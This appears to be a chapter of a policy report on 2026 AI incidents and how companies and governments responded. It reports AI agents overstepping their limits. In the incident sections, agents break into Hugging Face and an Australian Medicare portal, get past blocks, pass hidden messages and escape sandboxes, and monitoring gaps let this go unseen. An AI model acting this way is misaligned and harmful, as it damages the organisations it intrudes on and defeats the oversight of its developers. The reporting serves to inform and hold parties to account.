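| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over part of its research system and takes that part offline |
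| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials online and break into the company's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads it to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and link the two cases; OpenAI starts containment |
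| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models most involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had detected the intrusion partly with its own AI tools. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used an open model from Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers.

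OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The staff who answered the alert of 27 June knew that agents were using OpenAI's systems to pass messages. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not understand this. They let the tests restart after repairs, which held for about a day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

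The technical report also acknowledges that the monitoring OpenAI uses on its commercial products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. OpenAI wasn't using that monitoring on this test, although the test was designed to bring out the most dangerous behaviour its models were capable of.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered its own intrusion within days. The Australian government learned of one from OpenAI, twelve weeks late.

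On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had repeatedly blocked it. The agent read public and non-public files, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that this is believed to be the first known breach of a government system by a rogue AI agent.

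OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for about 55 of those days and had known about it for the other 29 without telling the agency.

The government then added its own delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and texts that a minister released in November, reports that the email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, 110 days after the breach.

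Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said OpenAI had taken far too long, and that Sam Altman had accepted that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch". The minister responsible for the public service admitted that her side could have managed its inbox better. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare breach was apparently not among them, probably because OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on its "Slow Track". Delaying publication of a security flaw until it is fixed is sensible, but it does not justify waiting a month to tell the owner privately.

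### Other incidents

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack also got into four other services. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, which would include Google and Meta, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.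 Most were presumably less serious, since few others have drawn comparable attention, but they make it hard to blame the summer's events on one careless company.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI made the largest changes. Right after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models on some research jobs, including jobs where a model could execute code. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. The delay lasted longer for its biggest planned training run. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes that run as still on hold in late August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

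Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company began rewriting its safety framework. It had a second reason to do so, because its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest danger level for cyber-attacks. OpenAI also said it would monitor Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests, according to an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This closes the gap acknowledged in the technical report, at least for Astra.

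In September another research model got past the new defences by exploiting a configuration error, which gave it limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models on 20 September. It then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and said none offered an easy way out that its monitoring would have missed.

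The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, the public could not have known that one of the year's best-known safety measures had ended. No outside body had to agree that the repairs were good enough before training resumed.

In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI changed its behaviour at a financial cost by holding back a nearly finished product, though it may have feared another scandal as much as the model itself.

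Anthropic halted cyber tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November it held back the general release of its next models. Both companies had weakened their pledges to pause before these events, so no promise obliged them to stop, and they could decide for themselves when to start again.

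### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. They received more than a thousand full transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

This was far more access than outsiders normally get. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but METR says the company was forthcoming and twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps in their evidence. The extra time gave METR a much fuller set of transcripts. The result was a detailed public account of how the agents behaved, which no testing institute or regulator has produced.

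But OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repair plans. The reviewers could therefore explain what the agents did but not judge why OpenAI failed to stop them in June. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, though METR says the report notes every important removal.

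METR also acknowledged that its work is limited by its dependence on good relations with companies. It wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again, and that these considerations affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Even an honest investigator is in a weak position if it needs a company's permission for the next investigation.

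In a second, more restricted review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This time the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

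In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and denies punishing them for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

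Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not published its evidence. The three feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. That had not happened by late October, when OpenAI was still talking about future work with METR and other evaluators. The dismissals may do harm even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Outside reviewers rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who have just seen three colleagues escorted out are likely to be more cautious.

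### What public authorities did

Governments did less in response than the companies and their invited reviewers. The table lists the main steps each authority took and the power it relied on.

| Authority | Response | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic | The AI Act, which exempts testing before a model reaches the market |
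| California | Said that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported; the governor then asked for stronger rules | SB 53, which leaves out most escapes that hurt nobody |
| US Congress | Members introduced two bills, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | Power to investigate, but no law on frontier models to apply |
| Federal Trade Commission | Is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Laws against unfair and deceptive business practices |
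| British AI Security Institute | Tested models for unauthorised actions and published results | None over developers, who give it access voluntarily |
| Australian government | Set up a taskforce, a rapid review and a forensic investigation | Existing law, if the investigators find an offence |

Some of these steps were not really responses to the break-ins. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official had on 30 September confirmed the FTC's inquiry, but according to Axios the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Both bills in Congress appeared on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, so their sponsors must have written most of the text earlier, although the incidents gave them a better argument for the bills.

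The British institute's tests are the best evidence of whether the problem is shrinking. In September it reported on a simulation in which models could attack targets outside their assigned task. In 29.2% of runs, an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off completed an attack that nobody had requested, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, was 6.3%. These results suggest that OpenAI had not trained the tendency out of its newer model. They don't show how often customers will see such behaviour, because the public version of Astra has filters that the tested one lacked.

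No authority is known to have fined a developer over the incidents or ordered one to stop any activity. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. If a person had broken into the same servers, intent would have been central to any prosecution, but it is unclear how the law should treat a break-in that no person intended.

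Australia may go furthest. Its government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the taskforce's findings will inform it. But Australia has no frontier developer, so its law would have to apply to an American company whose agent was running on computers abroad.

### Did the system learn or fail?

The hopeful reading is that the system worked roughly as Bostrom's critics expected. Capability grew gradually, something went wrong that was survivable, and people learned from it. OpenAI admitted responsibility a day after linking the attack to its models. It published an account of its mistakes, accepted an outside review, stopped valuable work twice and shelved a model. It also called the incident a "warning shot", which gave its competitors good reason to check their own tests.

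Much of the improvement is real. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models over limited internet access. None of the earlier evidence from company policies or testing institutes showed a developer giving up so much because of a safety problem. OpenAI also responded more quickly than it had in the summer. Between late May and early July, its staff had seen agents break the rules three times and had let the work continue or resume within days.

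The critics' strongest evidence is that OpenAI became aware of the attack about a week after it began, when Hugging Face had already detected it. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation on 19 July came from its own monitoring, not from Hugging Face's announcement, so OpenAI would probably have traced the attack eventually. But the agents had been in Hugging Face's systems for days when the investigation began, and a more capable group of agents might have used that time to copy itself or hide.

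The Medicare breach supports the hopeful reading less well, even though the developer found it. The victim never noticed, and Australians know about the breach only because OpenAI chose to search its old records and send an email. Many of the other organisations that OpenAI has notified may also have learned of their breaches only this way. A developer that didn't search would have had nothing to report, and its record would look cleaner. A law requiring prompt reports would have shortened the delay by at most the 29 days after OpenAI found the Medicare breach, because OpenAI didn't know about it for the first 55 days.

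The scope of outside investigations also depended on companies' goodwill. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent inquiry while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a law requiring companies, after serious incidents, to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air accidents. METR itself has asked companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

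A legal right of access would have let somebody examine why OpenAI's staff saw the warnings in May and June and carried on, a question OpenAI left out of the review. The best argument for leaving the reviews voluntary is that engineers speak more freely to guests than to officials, and METR did get a great deal of cooperation. But air accident investigators also depend on frank witnesses, and airlines don't decide which dates those investigators look at.

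On balance, OpenAI learned more from the summer's break-ins than governments did. It now watches its research models more closely and has shown that it will stop work when they escape. Governments mostly learned that their laws did not fit what had happened. If agents from a less open company had broken into the Medicare portal in December, Australia would still have had to rely on the company to report it.

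## Proposals to slow or stop AI development

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, AI company staff and eventually the head of a leading developer have asked the industry to slow down or stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some work on their own, but no appeal has yet led to an industry-wide slowdown or a law requiring one.

### From the pause letter to Amodei's essay

The Future of Life Institute published the first prominent appeal in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while developers and outside experts wrote shared safety rules. If the laboratories refused, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company,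 xAI, that July.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Executives could easily sign because it didn't commit them to doing anything. The statement probably made extinction a more respectable subject for ministers before the Bletchley summit, though the same executives had also warned Rishi Sunak in person.

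The Future of Life Institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but the company heads who had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 did not.

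In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

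The first step is the easiest, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind. Coordinating the pace of progress is harder, and rivals that agree to hold back products may also face problems under competition law. The White House accord, which Amodei, Musk and four other executives signed later that month, provided for outside auditors but included no agreement to slow down.

Even the evaluators seem to have made limited progress. The clearest example of outsiders working inside a developer is still the two short reviews that METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in the summer, before either company made its promise. In late October OpenAI was still discussing further work with METR and other evaluators. An embedded evaluator would be more useful than one who arrives after an accident, but only if the company can't choose which weeks the evaluator observes or end the arrangement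 after a critical report.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would have halted the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 23 September he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which would restrict AI models instead. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

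The Act combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The table is based on reports in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

| | Pause | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
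| What it forbids | Training, modifying or fine-tuning these systems, and deploying any that are still unreleased | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such AI |
| When it ends | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set the required safety rules | Only if Congress repeals it |

After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

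The pause would cover many models besides the most advanced ones, because its threshold is the same as the EU's, which dozens of models had already passed by mid-2025. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold each year. Because the pause also covers modification and fine-tuning, it could stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a safety fault, unless the law made an exception.

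The bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which could have outlawed some chatbots already on sale. By the time the bill was ready, a system had to exceed human performance in most domains, according to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This is closer to Bostrom's definition, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds, but still much broader. Neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

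The bill also restricts systems that could help create superintelligence. Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If capability rises quickly once AI systems do most AI research, this restriction matters more than the ban on superintelligence, because a regulator who waited for a finished superintelligence would act too late.

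People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property. A large developer could treat SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million as a minor cost, but its executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

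Both versions remain in committee, and their prospects are poor. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, rules out mandatory licensing before release. In September he told the UN General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence", apparently using the word as his new name for AI in general. After the Democrats won both chambers, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked her party to make the pause and the ban its priority from the first day. But the Democrats lack the votes to override a veto, and many prefer milder bills.

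More surprisingly, several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued against gambling on a technology that could turn out either wonderfully or disastrously. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome on the current path is an existential catastrophe. These employees are a small, self-selected group, but unlike politicians, they risk their careers by supporting the bill.

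### What the public wants

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to CityNews. The article quotes only those two words from the poll. People who hold this view may want a ban, a safety law or only more time to adjust at work, so the result does not show that 64% support the Sanders–Casar bill.

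The November elections are no clearer, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local measures to restrict data centres passed. He attributes the votes mainly to worries about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Such restrictions can still slow AI by limiting companies' computing power. Opposition to data centres is also bringing together unusual allies such as Sanders and Bannon, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

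Campaigners are trying to turn this discontent into support for a halt. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to stop all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it time to write good laws.

### Why it is costly to slow down alone

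A developer may want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down first. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. Reaching superintelligence first is worth 100 points, arriving together is worth 50 each, and losing is worth nothing. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, and its chance is 10% if both slow down and 40% if either races. If both slow down, they arrive together. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. With these invented numbers, the expected scores are as follows, with A's first:

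| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45, 45 | 0, 60 |
| A races | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

If B slows down, A gets 60 points by racing and 45 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and expect 30 points each, although each would expect 45 if both slowed down.

The zeros represent Trump's view that there would probably be no second place. An agreement to share the gains, which Bostrom proposed in 2014, would change the result. If A and B had to split the 100 points no matter who won, A would get only 30 from racing alone, less than the 45 from slowing down together.

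The result also depends on how dangerous the developers think racing is. If the chance of catastrophe from racing were 70%, a developer that raced alone would expect only 30 points, so neither would gain by abandoning a joint slowdown. With these payoffs, abandoning it stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe reaches 55%. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", which is well below that threshold. A developer can therefore sincerely fear the technology and still find it rational to race. Even above 55%, a developer that slows down alone gets nothing, so each needs good reason to believe that the other will slow down too.

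The same reasoning applies to countries. A law like the Sanders–Casar bill could stop American companies from racing each other, but it would not bind Chinese ones. The bill's sponsors recognise this and want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Export controls can slow a rival without its consent, but they give it no reason to trust an American promise to stop.

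### What a joint slowdown would have to verify

The numbers above also give a rough idea of how good verification must be. Suppose A and B agree to slow down, but A secretly races. If B does not notice, A expects 60 points. If B notices early enough to start racing again, A expects 30. A then does better by keeping the agreement only if B has a more than 50% chance of noticing in time.

To have that chance, each side would need to know where the other's large clusters of AI chips are, including any it has not declared. Sales records would help, though the new American chip rule tracks only Chinese customers.

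Each side would also need to know what the chips are doing. An idle data centre is fairly easy to recognise, because it uses little electricity. But a complete shutdown would cut off existing customers, so governments might prefer to ban only large training runs. Inspectors would then have to tell training from ordinary use. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers.

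Progress through better methods is the hardest to detect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a third of the computing power set as the Sanders–Casar threshold, and developing a new algorithm may take only a few researchers and a small experiment. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute address this by calling for a global ban on research into better algorithms as well as on advanced AI and its computing infrastructure. Enforcing such a ban would require much more intrusive surveillance than counting chips.

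A short, limited pause is easier to check. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced and near a dangerous threshold, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest AI centres were idle. The dialogue the two governments announced in September 2026 includes no such inspections.

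### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom now argues that a long delay could cost more lives than it saves. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, which a superintelligence might be able to cure.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would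 fall to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of catastrophe now, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula recommends waiting about eight months.

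About 170,000 people die each day, so a one-year delay would mean about 62 million deaths that a successful launch might have prevented. If the delay reduces the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, it saves 2% of eight billion people in expectation, or 160 million lives, and is worth it. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by the same proportion, the delay saves only 40 million lives in expectation, fewer than are lost by waiting. This comparison is generous to the case against delay because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths as soon as it arrived.

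Bostrom's eight-month answer also assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which is the constant death rate that gives an average of 40 remaining years. That would be 200 million deaths a year, about three times the real number, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With the real current death rate of about 0.8%, his formula gives an optimal wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is probably somewhat too long, because more of today's population will die each year as it ages.

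The answer also depends on other assumptions. The next table, which uses figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumption added | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | Launch immediately |
| People value each future year 3% less than the one before | 29 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch immediately |
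| Each extra year of life adds less value than the last | 4.4 years |

Bostrom's more elaborate models divide the time before a system's launch into two periods. Before anyone can build the system, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment.

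This recommendation depends on researchers being able to study a dangerous system without losing control of it. OpenAI's agents escaped during this kind of testing. The recommendation also depends on a developer having time to pause. Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause is one in which the frontrunner uses up its lead, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months.

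The models count only people alive now. They leave out future generations, whose possible existence is the main reason many philosophers consider extinction far worse than the deaths of eight billion people. They also leave out more exotic questions, such as the moral status of digital minds. Bostrom planned a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, but wrote that it might never get done. He states that the paper does not support any particular policy on its own.

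### The fear of a permanent ban

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push work into secret or military projects, or allow chips and algorithms to keep improving, so that AI capabilities jump suddenly when the pause ends. He also worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

He suggests two ways this might happen. People may keep putting off a frightening step, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or each generation of leaders may be healthy enough to prefer waiting and find its own reasons for delay. Competition would normally prevent this, so he worries most about a single dominant developer or an international body that controls the timing. The Sanders–Casar pause has a similar weakness. It lasts until the new department is fully staffed, so Congress could prolong it by withholding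 money for hiring.

Bostrom had already raised the fear of a permanent ban in a 2023 interview with UnHerd, though he thought one unlikely and still wanted people to worry more about AI than they did. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects replies from people who favour strong action. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe, but thought society was far more likely to do too little than too much. Mowshowitz put the chance of a permanent halt below 10%, and doubted that public attitudes could stay fixed for so long. He would accept a risk of more than 2%, but far less than 50%, to avoid a permanent halt.

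The record since 2023 favours Bensinger. The United States has not adopted even a temporary pause, and its president has promised to encourage superintelligence. A permanent ban would also need almost every capable country to keep enforcing it. But public opinion can change quickly after an accident, and the Sanders–Casar bill would impose a permanent ban without the October 2025 statement's conditions for lifting it.

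The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responded more harshly to the 2026 paper. In *full speed ahead*, he wrote that the paper mostly argues for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom wants to extend, and he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic worried that advocates of faster AI development would quote the surgery comparison and ignore the assumptions behind it. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the interests of existing people the only correct standard, but that they may be part of a more plausible view.

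That is a fair defence of studying the question, but a weaker defence of the 97% figure, because an average doesn't show who bears the losses. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can mean the expected share of people who die at the launch. Under his simplest model, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would then be slightly better than not launching, as long as the other three could expect to live for 1,400 years.

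## How the responses compare in authority, speed and resources

None of the eight responses described so far does well on all five criteria: duty, enforcement, timing, resources and effect on behaviour. The table shows where each response stood in early December 2026. It leaves out the American chip controls, which bind exporters rather than AI developers.

| Response | Duty | Enforcement | Timing | Resources | Changed behaviour |
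|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises | Each company, under rules it can rewrite | None from outside | Frameworks since 2023; pause pledges since weakened | Set by each company, mostly undisclosed | Some stronger safeguards |
| Testing institutes | No developer has to take part | None | Often test before release | £66 million a year in Britain, $10 million in the US | Companies repaired flaws; no known delay |
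| Summits, UN bodies and US–China talks | Governments, through non-binding texts | None | Thresholds promised for 2025 never appeared | A few dozen experts | Helped produce a dozen company frameworks |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models sold in the EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; removal from the market | Enforceable weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | 38 staff on the AI safety team | Companies handed over information |
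| US federal government | Six companies, under a voluntary accord | Export controls only | Biden's reporting duty ended in January 2025 | The $10 million testing centre and a new task force | Briefly blocked access to new Anthropic models |
| US state laws | Large developers | Fines of $1 million to $3 million | California since January 2026; Illinois audits from 2028 | Mostly existing state agencies | Little public evidence yet |
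| Response to the 2026 break-ins | Few existing laws applied | No known penalty | OpenAI began containment about a week after the attack began | Six days on site for outside reviewers | OpenAI paused training and shelved a model |
| Proposals to slow or stop | Nobody yet | Only if Congress acts | Appeals since March 2023 | Campaign groups | No industry-wide slowdown |

### Who can stop a model

The EU has the strongest AI law, Britain has the best-staffed testing institute and the United States has most of the leading developers. No government has both Britain's testing staff and the European Commission's powers over American companies, which together would make a serious regulator.

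The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, and the US Commerce Department can use export controls to keep one from foreign users. Neither power was designed to stop a training run or an internal test, which is where the agents escaped in 2026. The company's managers decide whether to stop one, and there may be very few of them. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that any four of them can decide an ordinary issue.

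Companies made the most expensive changes in behaviour without any legal duty to do so. OpenAI's pauses are the main example. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

This doesn't show that voluntary restraint works better than law. The Commission had held its powers for only four months by December, and a company that fixes something for a regulator may never announce it. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a reason to act that other developers lacked, because their own agents had just broken into other people's systems.

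Anthropic's prospectus, the document it wrote for investors before selling shares, suggests how far such restraint might go. In it, the company says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a promise to host outside evaluators but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

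### How ready 24 countries are

A failure at an American or Chinese developer could affect any country, so what other governments have in place also matters. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a study of this for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The study covers 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, Egypt and Ethiopia, and uses public information up to 31 August 2026.

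The researchers divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 indicators. For each indicator they answered several yes-or-no questions, 130 in all, such as whether a law requires anyone to report AI incidents. The combination of answers put each country in one of five tiers for that indicator. The researchers describe a country in either of the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

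Countries reached the top two tiers in 51% of assessments on institutions and organisation, 44% on monitoring and responding to risks, 41% on international coordination, 36% on verification, 34% on technical safety and testing, and 27% on accountability.

On the individual indicators, 16 of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only seven had them for funding and carrying out the government's own AI governance. Six had them for reporting incidents and five for controlling how companies deploy AI. Governments have found it easier to set up committees or adopt standards than to build systems for reporting incidents.

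The study mostly measures what exists on paper, although some higher tiers also require evidence of action. To reach the second-highest tier on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of an authority receiving or handling a real incident. One such record doesn't show that the channel would work in an emergency. Australia's Medicare agency had a working inbox, but its staff took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email.

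The result on deployment may even be too generous. To reach the top two tiers, a country must have suspended or restricted an AI product, but the reason need not involve catastrophe. An order like the one Italy's privacy regulator issued in January 2025 to block DeepSeek's chatbot would count. Other rules lower the scores. The researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, and they excluded general cybersecurity laws, some of which would apply to a break-in by an AI agent. Several Chinese AI companies contributed to the report, so it isn't fully independent of the industry, but few of its findings are favorable to any government.

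### Legislation and the growth of AI capability

METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The next table shows its estimates for the best models it had measured, alongside the time governments took to bring in their main rules.

| Measure | Proposed or announced | Enforceable or in use | Time taken | Task length at the start and end |
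|---|---|---|---|---|
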